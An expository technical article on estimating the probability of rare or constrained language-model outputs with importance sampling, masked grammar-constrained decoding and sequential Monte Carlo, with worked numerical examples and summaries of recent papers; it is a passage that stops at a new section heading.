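# Estimating how often rare or constrained outputs occur when a language model's generation is steered

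## Rare outputs and the reweighting correction

A language model generates text by random sampling, so one prompt can yield many different outputs. Rare-event estimation estimates how often a kind of output occurs when it is too uncommon to count directly, such as a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse, or an out-of-place word in a story. The usual method is importance sampling, a statistical technique much older than language models. An evaluator draws outputs from a biased version of the model, in which the rare kind is common, and multiplies each rare output's contribution to the count by a weight that corrects for the bias. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the bias, since the weights are easy to compute.

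Even very rare harmful outputs matter when a model is used at large scale. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to an OpenAI page cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). If one message in a million drew a harmful reply, there would be about 2,500 harmful replies a day. A tester who read 10,000 replies beforehand would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

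### How an output gets its probability

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws one, and the model runs again on the text so far with that token added. Generation stops at an end marker or a length limit. The probability of a whole output y, made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, is therefore a product:

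p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation omits. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. Calculating the probability of any one of them takes little compute, but there are too many to list.

Sampling settings change these probabilities, so the target model, meaning the model being studied, must include both the network and its deployment settings. The difference can be large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers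 per request at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

The event is the set of outputs that the evaluator wants to count, and the event probability, written μ, is the chance that one draw from the target model lands in it:

μ = Σ p(y), summed over every output y in the event

Any yes-or-no property of the finished text can define an event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a readability score that falls in a chosen range. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose combined tool calls delete important data. For harmfulness, a judge, usually another model, decides which outputs count, so its mistakes become part of the event. This matters for the 74.0% because a judge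 that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce at least one hit on about 63% of requests at 10,000 answers each. The rate of hits on each request is therefore better evidence about the model than the number of requests with at least one hit.

Both the prompt and the output that the model samples for it can be random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a model that always takes its top token, and estimate how often a randomly drawn prompt leads to a given token. Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and most of the other work on steered generation instead fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's sampling produces an unwanted output. A deployed system has both kinds of randomness, and its overall rate is the average of μ over the prompts it receives. Individual prompts can differ greatly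 from that average. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can change its μ by several orders of magnitude.

### Why counting fails

The obvious estimate is a tally. Draw N outputs from the target model, count the K that fall in the event, and report K/N. This is direct sampling, and it is right on average. Each draw is a coin toss with chance μ, so the variance of K/N is μ(1 − μ)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the relative error:

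√((1 − μ) / (Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ)

Precision depends only on the expected number of hits, Nμ. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits, which means 10⁸ draws at μ = 10⁻⁶. At μ = 10⁻⁹ it means 10¹¹ draws, the figure Yang and colleagues give. They also timed GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, at 0.0046 seconds per ten-token output on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, generating 10¹¹ outputs would take more than fourteen years. Liu and colleagues suggest a looser standard of around 10⁶ draws for an event with probability near 10⁻⁵. That gives about ten hits and a relative error of about 32%, which is enough to estimate the order of magnitude but not much more.

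More often, testers see no hits. If the event has probability μ, the chance of missing it in all N outputs is (1 − μ)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for μ gives roughly −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on μ. With ten thousand clean outputs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean outputs. This is still only an upper bound and, as Wu and Hilton point out, a tester with a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

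At these sample sizes, the estimate is correct on average but not usable in any single run. With μ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 draws, about 99 runs in 100 have no hits and give an estimate of zero. The remaining run has a single hit and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high.

### The importance sampling identity

Suppose the evaluator can draw from some other distribution q, the proposal, under which the event is common. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum for μ by q(y) changes nothing:

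μ = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)], both sums over the event

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. A draw y inside the event contributes its importance weight, w(y) = p(y)/q(y), and a draw outside contributes zero. With N draws from the proposal, and Φ(y) standing for 1 inside the event and 0 outside, the estimator is

μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ)

Its expected value is exactly μ for every N, however heavy the steering.

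Because p and q are both products over tokens, the weight is the product of the per-token ratios p/q. To compute it, the evaluator generates an output with the steered model and records the probability of each token drawn. The evaluator then runs the unsteered target model once over the finished text to get its probability for each of those tokens, and multiplies the resulting ratios. This requires token probabilities from both models, so an interface that returns only text is not enough. Both sets of probabilities must account for the sampling settings in use. If the target model runs at a low temperature in deployment, its raw probabilities would give an estimate for the model without that temperature setting.

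For example, suppose an output is four tokens, each drawn independently, and the token A has probability 0.1 at each step. The event AAAA then has probability μ = 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. If steering raises the probability of A to 0.5 at each step, the proposal produces AAAA with probability 0.5⁴ = 1/16, and each hit has weight (0.1/0.5)⁴ = 0.0016. In 1,600 draws from the proposal, the evaluator should expect 100 hits, which would give an estimate of 100 × 0.0016 / 1,600 = 0.0001, equal to μ. If the evaluator instead took 1,600 draws from the target model, they would most likely contain no hits.

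The identity holds provided that the support of the proposal q, the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability, includes every output that belongs to the event and that the target model can produce. Yang and colleagues state the condition in this form. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to cover everything the target model can produce, inside the event or outside it. This stronger condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an output outside the event contributes zero whatever its weight. The proposal may also produce outputs that the target model cannot. These get weight zero, so they waste draws but do not invalidate the identity.

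Suppose the event grows to include BBBB, with B also at 0.1 per token, so that μ = 0.0002. If the proposal never produces B, the condition fails and the estimate settles at 0.0001. More draws don't correct the error, and the sample doesn't reveal it, because the missing outputs never appear. Language models usually give every token some probability, however small, so a steered model tends to satisfy the condition in principle. Settings that cut off unlikely tokens can break it. If the steered model and the target model each discard their own least likely tokens, the steered model may discard a token that the target model keeps.

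### The proposal that would need only one draw

Some proposals are far better than others, and one is perfect. It is the target model restricted to the event, with every probability scaled up by the same factor:

q*(y) = p(y)/μ inside the event, and 0 outside

Every draw from q* is a hit with weight p(y)/q*(y) = μ, so a single draw gives μ exactly and the estimator has zero variance.

The formula contains μ, which is the unknown. One could draw from q* without knowing μ, by sampling the target model and throwing away everything outside the event, but each output kept would cost about 1/μ draws, and that is direct sampling again. Nor does generating from q* one token at a time get around the problem. Write g for the chance that a partial output, continued by the target model, ends in the event. The perfect proposal would then pick the next token u with probability

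p(u | text so far) · g(text so far + u) / g(text so far)

In words, each token's ordinary probability goes up or down according to how much the token raises or lowers the chance of ending in the event. However, g is hard to compute because its value at any point is a sum over all possible continuations. Its value before the first token is μ itself, as Yang and colleagues observe, so computing g exactly would already solve the estimation problem.

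An evaluator can still aim for q* by seeking a proposal that produces the event often and keeps the target model's relative probabilities among the outputs in that event. The second property is called coverage. Methods differ mostly in how they approximate this ideal. Some change the model's activations or weights, while sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial outputs in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping others.

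### Where the variance comes from

The estimator is unbiased, so its error comes from variance, and that variance splits into the two things just named. Yang and colleagues build their method on this split, which takes only a few lines to derive.

Let r be the proposal's event rate, the fraction of its draws that hit. Inside the event, let P(y) = p(y)/μ be the share of the event's probability that the target model puts on output y, and let Q(y) = q(y)/r be the proposal's share. The weight of a hit is then (μ/r) · P(y)/Q(y). The variance of μ̂ is 1/N times the average of w²Φ minus μ², and since a fraction r of the draws are hits,

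average of w²Φ = r · (μ/r)² · Σ Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y))² = (μ²/r) · (1 + χ²)

where χ² = Σ Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y) − 1)². This is the chi-square divergence between the two sets of shares. It is zero when they agree exactly, and it grows fastest where the proposal gives an output much less than its due. Subtracting μ² and dividing by N leaves

variance of μ̂ = (μ²/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

The first term in the brackets is the error from missing the event, and the second is the error from hitting it in the wrong proportions. Direct sampling is the special case q = p. It hits the event in the right proportions, so χ² = 0, but r is only μ, and the bracketed expression becomes (1 − μ)/μ, which agrees with the binomial formula. Steering raises r but may also raise χ².

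The bracket is the relative variance of one draw. Dividing it by the square of the acceptable relative error gives the number of draws needed. For AAAA, the relative variance is 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999 under direct sampling and (15/16)/(1/16) = 15 under the proposal with A at 0.5. There is no mismatch term because the event contains only one output, whose share of the event's probability is 1 under both distributions. A 10% relative error therefore requires 1,500 draws from the proposal, compared with about a million under direct sampling.

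The same proposal fits the two-member event, AAAA or BBBB, very poorly. Raising A from 0.1 to 0.5 takes probability from every other token. If the other probabilities shrink in proportion, B falls from 0.1 to about 0.056, and BBBB becomes roughly ten times rarer. The hit rate is still about 1/16, but almost all the hits are AAAA, even though BBBB makes up half of the event under the target model.

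| Event | Sampling | Event rate r | Mismatch χ² | Relative variance per draw | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | direct | 0.0001 | 0 | 9,999 | 999,900 |
| AAAA | A at 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 15 | 1,500 |
| AAAA or BBBB | direct | 0.0002 | 0 | 4,999 | 499,900 |
| AAAA or BBBB | A at 0.5 | 0.0625 | about 1,640 | about 26,250 | about 2.6 million |

The steered estimator in the last row is unbiased and hits the event more than 300 times as often as plain counting, yet it needs five times as many draws. A single run would usually look fine, because about 98.5% of runs of 1,600 draws contain no BBBB. Those runs have around 100 hits with identical weights and give an estimate close to 0.0001, half the true value. In the other runs, BBBB appears with a weight of about 10.5, and the estimate jumps to more than thirty times the true value.

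Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling, which can make an intractable problem easy, can also give infinite variance. For a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit, the variance is finite as long as the support condition holds, because it is a sum of finitely many finite terms. It can still be very large, as the table shows.

The split also helps in deciding how hard to steer. With perfect coverage, a proposal that hits the event one time in ten has a relative variance of 9, so 900 draws give a 10% error. Raising the hit rate further can save at most those 900 draws, but letting χ² grow can add far more. A proposal that hits 90% of the time with χ² = 1,000 has a relative variance of about 1,111, while one that hits only 1% of the time in the right proportions has 99. Yang and colleagues describe how a large χ² tends to arise in real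 text. A steered model can reach the event through wording that the target model would hardly ever use, and so rarely produce the natural phrasings by which the target model would reach it.

### Effective sample size

An evaluator cannot compute χ² directly, since it involves the target model's shares across the whole event. What the evaluator does have is the list of weights. The customary summary of that list is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that a set of unequally weighted draws is supposed to be worth:

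effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is N when all N weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. The formula is a rule of thumb, and its meaning depends on which draws are included. Yang and colleagues compute it over the whole batch and over the hits alone, dividing each result by the number of draws included.

The effective sample size of the whole batch measures how far the proposal has moved from the target model in general, which is a poor guide to precision on a rare event. In the AAAA example, 1,600 steered draws have a whole-batch effective sample size of about 221, yet they estimate μ more precisely than a million direct draws would. 1,600 direct draws have an effective sample size of 1,600 but will usually contain no AAAA.

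The effective sample size is closer to what an evaluator needs when it is computed over the hits alone. The common factor μ/r cancels, and as the number of draws grows, the effective sample size divided by the number of hits tends to 1/(1 + χ²), which isolates the mismatch inside the event. But the calculation includes only the outputs that were drawn. In the two-member example, the typical run has 100 hits, all on AAAA, and an effective sample size of 100, even though it misses half of the event. If one BBBB is added to that run, the effective sample size of the 101 hits drops to 1.03.

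## Forcing tokens and grammars by masking

The simplest way to steer a model is to ban tokens. Before each draw, a program works out which next tokens would break a rule, sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one. If the output must be valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, the first token has to open a brace or a bracket, so the program bans all others. This technique is called masked decoding, and developers use it mostly to get output that other software can read. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, name two open-source libraries, Outlines and XGrammar, and the OpenAI API among the systems that use it. A masked model is also a proposal distribution, and its importance weights take almost no computation.

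### The weight of a masked output

Call the total probability that the target model gives to the permitted tokens at step t the allowed mass, mₜ. Rescaling divides the probability of each permitted token by mₜ. The ratio p/q for the token drawn is therefore mₜ, whichever permitted token it was, and the weight of a finished output is the product of the allowed masses along its path:

w(y) = p(y)/q(y) = m₁ · m₂ · … · m_T

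The sampler already computes every mₜ to rescale. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the weight is therefore a by-product of sampling, so the evaluator does not have to run the target model over the text a second time.

If every output of the masked model obeys the rule, then every draw is a hit. By the importance sampling identity, the mean weight is then an unbiased estimate of μ, the probability that the unconstrained model obeys the rule. This probability is also the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, which draws from the unconstrained model and discards invalid outputs.

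Masking can give the exact answer in one draw. It does so for the event AAAA or BBBB from the previous section, where A and B each have probability 0.1 per token. The mask permits A or B at the first step, with an allowed mass of 0.2, and then only the same letter at each of the next three steps, with an allowed mass of 0.1 each time. Every draw therefore has weight 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.0002, which equals μ. The proposal that only raised the probability of A needed about 2.6 million draws for a 10% error.

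Per draw, masking estimates μ at least as accurately as direct sampling. No allowed mass exceeds 1, so each weight w is at most 1, and the average of w² is at most the average of w, which is μ. The variance of one draw is therefore at most μ − μ², the variance under direct sampling. The less the weights vary, the greater the improvement. Every draw is a hit, so the event rate r is 1 and the only remaining error is the mismatch term χ².

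### An example with two first tokens

Suppose a model generates outputs of two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second makes the output valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The unconstrained model produces a valid output with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, and 0.09/0.099, or 91%, of its valid outputs start with B.

The mask allows both first tokens, since each can be followed by a valid ending. The allowed mass at the first step is therefore 1, and the masked model samples A 90% of the time, as the target model does. At the second step the mask removes the invalid endings, which leaves an allowed mass of 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

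| First token | Share of masked draws | Weight | Share × weight | True share of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% |
| B | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% |

Without the weights, only 10% of the valid outputs appear to start with B. Applying the weights gives the correct values in the last two columns. The mean weight is 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099, and the outputs starting with B account for 0.09/0.099, or 91%, of the total weight. The estimate of this share is a ratio of two random sums, so it has a small bias in a finite sample, which disappears as the number of draws grows.

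Masking improves precision only modestly. The relative variance per draw is about 7.3 here, against 9.1 for direct sampling, so a 10% error takes about 730 draws rather than 910. Every masked draw is a hit, but masking saves only a fifth of the draws because it takes effect after the first token is chosen, and that choice matters most. Estimates from small samples can also be misleading. Ten masked draws contain no B about 35% of the time, in which case the estimate is exactly 0.01, a tenth of the true value, even though the effective sample size is the full ten.

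Masking also needs a rule that a program can check token by token. A judge of harmfulness normally reads finished text, and running one on every possible next token would take far too much computation. Loula and colleagues put the rules that are quick to check into the mask, then multiply the finished output's weight by the result of the slower check, which for a yes-or-no judge is 1 or 0. The estimate stays unbiased, but if the judge flags only one valid output in a million, the evaluator still needs a huge number of samples to find one.

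### When a token will appear

Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, used mask weights to answer questions about how a sequence will continue: which token comes K steps from now, when a given token next appears, whether A comes before B, and how many times a token occurs in the next K steps. Exact answers generally require summing over a number of continuations that grows exponentially with K.

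They express each question as a set of permitted tokens for every position, or as several such sets that don't overlap. For "a first appears at step K", the permitted tokens are everything except a for K − 1 steps, and then only a. If pₖ(a) is the model's probability for a at step k of a particular draw, the weight of that draw is

w = (1 − p₁(a)) · … · (1 − p_{K−1}(a)) · p_K(a)

The event "A before B" splits into infinitely many cases: token A appears at the first step, or neither token appears at the first step and A appears at the second, and so on. Adding up the cases through a fixed number of steps gives a lower bound on the probability. The probabilities of "A before B" and "B before A" should sum to one, so calculating both bounds shows how much probability is still unassigned. After thirty steps, less than 10% was unassigned for most of the datasets. Questions with the same early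 restrictions can share computation. For instance, one batch of draws that avoids A for ten steps can be used to estimate the probability that A first appears at any given step up to the eleventh.

Boyd and colleagues compared masked sampling with beam search, which extends a limited set of the most probable partial sequences at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the finished sequences gives a lower bound on μ with no sampling noise. The bound is close when a few continuations hold most of the probability, but nearly useless when thousands share it. A hybrid method runs beam search first and adds up the probabilities of the sequences it finds. It then removes those sequences from the masked proposal and samples to estimate the remainder. This usually helps, but the condition they derive for an improvement is not guaranteed to hold.

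The main experiments used LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, trained on four kinds of sequence: categories of products that Amazon customers reviewed, mobile apps opened, actions in online courses, and characters in Shakespeare. The vocabularies ranged from 29 to 98 items. For each dataset, the experiments took 1,000 histories and estimated the probability that the item that actually occurred at step K would first appear at that step, for K from 3 to 11. Every method had the same number of model calls. The hybrid had the lowest median error at every K on all four datasets, while beam search got worse quickly as K increased on three of them. Ten times as much computation cut the error of both masked sampling and the hybrid about threefold, consistent with an error that falls as 1/√N. Direct sampling returned estimates of zero throughout.

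They also tried GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with 100 histories and without the hybrid. The median errors, relative to the reference probability, were:

| First appearance at step | Masked sampling with weights | Beam search | Uniform draws from the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.4% | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 82.4% | 99.95% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 93.6% | 99.99% |

The last column gives results for a proposal that draws uniformly from the valid sequences, without using the model's probabilities. Nearly all the sequences it draws have negligible probability under the model, so a sample of 1,000 almost never includes the likely ones. In a separate test, on when a sentence would end, masked sampling had about a sixth of the variance of direct sampling for the same amount of computation.

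These results should be discounted somewhat as evidence about rare outputs. The reference values were exact only for the small vocabularies at K up to 4. In all other cases, including GPT-2, Boyd and colleagues computed the reference with the masked estimator itself, using 10,000 to 100,000 draws, so continuations that this estimator almost never samples could be missing from both the estimate and the reference. They also chose items that occurred in the data, so the typical event was far more common than one in a million.

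The advantage over direct sampling also shrinks with distance. In estimates of which item would come K steps ahead, with no restriction on the steps between, the reduction in variance fell toward zero as K increased. This is probably because, as in the A/B example, the mask acts only at the last step, after the draw has already taken a path that makes the item likely or unlikely. More draws still reduced the error. At 100 steps, going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws cut the median error on the app data from 59.8% to 15.6%. The median error on the review data was 2.1% with 10,000 draws.

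### What happens without the weights

Most people who use masked decoding want the outputs and have no interest in how often the unconstrained model would have produced them. They drop the weights, and the outputs then follow a different distribution from the model's own distribution over valid text. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the change for any two valid outputs y and y′, which in the notation used here is

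q(y)/q(y′) = [p(y)/p(y′)] · [w(y′)/w(y)]

The lower an output's weight, the more masked decoding over-produces it. In the A/B example, valid outputs starting with B should outnumber those starting with A by ten to one, but masked decoding produces nine of the A kind for each B, a ninetyfold shift in the ratio. Routine formatting also contributes to over-production. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) observes that most steps of a structured output are formatting, and often only one token is permitted. Masked decoding then emits that token with certainty and leaves out the factor for the model's own probability of writing it. This greatly boosts outputs full of punctuation that the model would rarely have chosen.

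Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, measured the effect with a tiny grammar (a set of rules that defines which strings are valid) that permits only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. They asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight chat model, for a binary string ending in 1. The model complied about 90% of the time without the mask and about 30% of the time with it. The model gives 0 and 1 similar chances as the first digit, but once the string starts with 0, the mask forces it to become 00000. In the paper's illustrative probabilities, 00000 has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion under the model, but masked decoding produces it half the time.

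Correct sampling would need the perfect proposal from the previous section, which includes the factor g, the probability that a partial output will end in the event. When the event is that the output is valid, Park and colleagues call g the expected future grammaticality. Masked decoding replaces g with 1 if any valid ending exists, however improbable, and with 0 otherwise.

Their algorithm, ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), improves that crude approximation with each draw:

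1. Give every prefix that has some valid ending a score of 1. The first draw is then ordinary masked decoding.
2. After each draw, go back along its path from the end. Give each banned token a score of 0, and replace the score of each prefix by the average score of its possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities.
3. Make the next draw with each token's probability multiplied by its current score and rescaled.

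In the A/B example, the first draw most likely starts with A. A's score then falls from 1 to 0.01 while B's is still 1, so the next draw starts with B with probability 0.1/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 92%. After a draw starts with B, B's score falls to 0.9 and the probability of starting with B settles at the correct 91%.

The scores never fall below the true chances and converge to them, as long as the model always finishes its outputs eventually. Park and colleagues use the scores to sample, but the score of the empty prefix also gives an upper bound on μ, since the true chance at that point is μ itself. In the example, the bound is 0.109 after a first draw that starts with A and 0.099 after both first tokens have appeared. Beam search gives a lower bound, and neither bound involves sampling error.

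In practice, ASAp converged unevenly. The team ran Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on 15 string-manipulation programs, 15 bit-vector arithmetic problems and six sentence-parsing tasks, drawing 2,000 samples for each. They compared an average computed from each method's samples with its target value under the model. Summed over problems, the squared difference was 1.242 for ASAp against 2.259 for masked decoding on the string programs, and 0.802 against 1.852 on the bit-vector problems. ASAp was slightly worse on the parsing tasks, at 0.159 against 0.109, though six tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. On some problems, ASAp's distribution had barely moved towards the target after 2,000 samples, and fine-tuning the model on similar tasks did not significantly change how fast it converged.

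Closer agreement with the model did not always produce better answers. On one string problem, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, while masked decoding did so in 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masked decoding 363. Masking happened to favour the most likely answer on the second problem, so removing its distortion would also remove that advantage.

### Faster corrections

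ASAp is slow because it detects an invalid region only by sampling from it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this as sampling without replacement. Where invalid continuations are dense, their number grows exponentially with length, and ASAp performs much like rejection sampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) keeps the same target distribution but approaches it with Markov chain methods, which repeatedly revise a complete output.

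Another option is to learn the missing chances in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) draws 1,000 unconstrained completions for each grammar, replays them through the parser that supplies the mask, and fits a correction that depends on the parser's state instead of the whole text. This approximation discards any information in the prefix that the grammar doesn't track. The state can also lag behind the text, because it changes only after a complete symbol, and a model's token may be only part of one. For example, the first few letters of an operator's name rule out some operators, but the state doesn't change until the name is complete.

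Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a simpler sequence model whose future tokens depend only on a limited internal state, to imitate the language model. For a rule expressed as a finite automaton (a diagram of states and permitted moves between them), they can calculate the simpler model's chance of reaching a valid ending from any point. The resulting proposal takes likely endings into account from the first token. The numerator of the weights still uses the language model's own probabilities, so errors in the imitation affect the variance of the estimate of μ but do not bias it.

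A better proposal matters most when draws are few. *GrammarRL* (2026) compared greedy masked decoding with several sampling methods that used ten outputs each, including one that corrected the masking bias with importance weights. On one task, Gloss, no sampling method gave meaningfully better answers than greedy decoding. The test scored answer quality rather than the accuracy of a frequency estimate, but the A/B example shows that ten weighted draws are a weak correction for either purpose.

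*Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) derives a similar distortion for masked diffusion models, which start from blanked-out text and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Even when sampling respects the constraint exactly in each pass, the finished outputs have the wrong distribution because the errors multiply from one pass to the next.

### Prefixes with no valid ending

The mean weight equals μ if every masked draw ends in a valid output, but many masks don't ensure that. A program that checks only the next token against the rule may let a draw reach a dead end, where no token is permitted and the rescaling would divide by zero. Even with a more careful mask, a length limit can cause an invalid output. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening braces in a JSON object. Each step is permitted because a long enough continuation could close all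 the braces, but the token budget runs out first. To their knowledge, all the deployed systems they mention have this weakness.

The estimate stays correct if failed draws get a weight of zero and remain in the count. Suppose that in the A/B example the mask after A is looser and permits tokens with a total mass of 0.02, half of it leading to a valid ending and half to a dead end. Then 45% of all draws fail, 45% are valid outputs starting with A, with weight 0.02, and 10% are valid outputs starting with B, with weight 0.9. The average over all draws is 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099, as before. If the software silently retries after a failure, the evaluator sees only the 55% that succeeded and gets 0.099/0.55 = 0.18, nearly twice the true value. The estimated share of valid outputs that start with B is still 91%, because failed draws add nothing to either sum in that ratio, so an evaluator who checked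 only the share would miss the error in the frequency.

A mask can also be too strict. If it bans a token that could have led to a valid output, the support condition fails and the estimate stays too low however many draws there are.

Dang and colleagues remove the dead ends for rules that a finite automaton can express. They work backwards from the length limit and mark every state from which a valid ending is reachable in exactly the number of steps that remain. During generation, the mask bans any token that leads to an unmarked state. Every draw therefore ends validly within the limit, so none are wasted. This also changes the event to "valid within the length limit", which matches the target model's event only if that model has the same limit. The marks show only whether a valid ending exists, so the mask treats a prefix whose one valid ending is extremely improbable the same as a prefix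 that almost always ends validly. The masked outputs therefore still need their weights.

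## Sequential Monte Carlo for constrained text

The weight of a masked output builds up token by token, so it is often clear halfway through a text that its final weight will be tiny. Importance sampling finishes such a text anyway. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead extends a fixed number of partial texts, called particles, in parallel. From time to time, it replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones.

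### The algorithm and its estimate

Loula and colleagues use the masked model as the proposal. Their version of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with N particles, each an empty text with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token from the masked model.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the allowed mass at that step. If a program also scores partial texts, multiply by the new text's score and divide by the old text's score.
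4. Compute the effective sample size. If it is below a chosen fraction of N, such as a third, resample: draw N particles with replacement, with chances proportional to their weights, and give each one the average weight from before the draw.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every particle has reached its end marker.

The optional score can come from any program that evaluates unfinished text, such as one that runs the code written so far. Each intermediate score enters the weight once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so they cancel and only the score of the finished text remains. The intermediate scores affect which particles survive, but not the quantity the algorithm estimates. However, a score of zero permanently removes a particle, so the program may give it only to text that can no longer end in the event.

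The estimate of μ is the average final weight, with failed particles counted as zero. If the algorithm resamples at every step, this average equals a product:

μ̂ = ū₁ · ū₂ · … · ū_T

Here ūₜ is the average, over the N particles, of the factor that step 3 applied at token t. Finished particles have a factor of 1. If the algorithm skipped the previous resampling step, the particles have unequal weights and ūₜ becomes a weighted average.

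This estimate is unbiased for any N. To see why, take g from the first section, the chance that a partial text, continued by the target model, ends in the event. Then follow the average of weight × g over the particles, which starts at μ. Extending a particle doesn't change its expected contribution, because the masked model draws token u with probability p(u)/m and the weight gains a factor of m:

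Σ m · [p(u)/m] · g(text + u) = Σ p(u) · g(text + u) = g(text)

Banned tokens would add nothing to the sum, since their g is zero. Resampling doesn't change a particle's expected contribution either. If W is the total weight, a particle with weight wᵢ receives N·wᵢ/W copies on average, each with weight W/N, so the expected total weight of its copies is still wᵢ. At the end, g is 1 for a valid output and 0 for a failed one, so the expected average weight is μ.

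*Divide-and-Conquer with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2014) credits the general result to a 2004 book by Pierre Del Moral. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) proves it for algorithms that resample at every step and notes that the proof extends to those that resample only when needed. For the result to hold, *Graphical model inference* (2019) requires that the resampling probabilities depend only on what has already happened and that the resampling method give each particle the right number of copies on average. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026), which uses a related algorithm to estimate the probability of a given string, also assumes that the run ends with probability one. As with single masked draws, failures must be included, so a run in which every particle fails counts as zero.

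### Three particles in the A/B example

In the A/B example, the first token is A 90% of the time. Suppose three particles draw A, A and B. The mask permits both letters, so all three weights are still 1 and there is no reason to resample. After the second token, the weights are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9, and the effective sample size is about 1.04. The algorithm then resamples, most likely producing three copies of the text that starts with B.

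If the output stops there, the estimate is the average weight, 0.307, with or without resampling. In 73% of runs, all three particles draw A, and the estimate is 0.01 instead of the true 0.099. Resampling can't improve the estimate in those runs because it can only copy prefixes that some particle has already drawn.

Resampling helps when the text is longer. Suppose a valid output needs five such pairs in a row, and each pair has the same probabilities regardless of what came before. Then μ = 0.099⁵, or about one in 105,000. Outputs with B in all five pairs make up 62% of this probability, but the masked model draws five Bs only once in 100,000 attempts. With resampling after each pair, most particles already have B in the first pair when they begin the second, and the same happens at each later pair.

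| Method | Outputs or particles for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 10.5 million |
| Masked draws with weights | 3.9 million |
| SMC, resampling after each pair | about 3,650 |
| SMC, all five letters before all five endings | at least 3.9 million |

Without resampling, the average squared weight is 8.27 times μ² for one pair and 8.27⁵ times μ² for five, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with length. With resampling, the estimate is a product of five independent averages, whose relative variances roughly add. This example is unusually favourable because in real text the probabilities at each step depend on what came before.

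In the last row of the table, the event has the same probability, but the weights differ too late to help. The model writes all five letters first, while every allowed mass is still 1, and then writes the five endings, so the letters are already fixed when the weights begin to differ. Probably none of the 3,650 particles will have five Bs, and resampling can only add noise. The same problem arises with a harmfulness judge that reads only finished text, unless the evaluator has some earlier signal.

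### Why the logarithm comes out low

People often report the logarithm of an SMC estimate because μ may span many orders of magnitude. Although the estimate is unbiased, its logarithm is on average at or below log μ (Jensen's inequality). For example, one estimate of 10μ and nine near zero average to about μ, but the nine low estimates pull the average logarithm well below log μ. When the errors are small, the shortfall is about half the relative variance of the estimate.

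With three particles in the two-token A/B example, the natural logarithm of the estimate averages −3.66, which corresponds to a probability of 0.026, about a quarter of the true value. An evaluator with several runs should therefore average the estimates before taking the logarithm. The shortfall shrinks as particles are added, so the average log estimate rises with N even though μ stays the same.

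### From probabilistic programs to code generation

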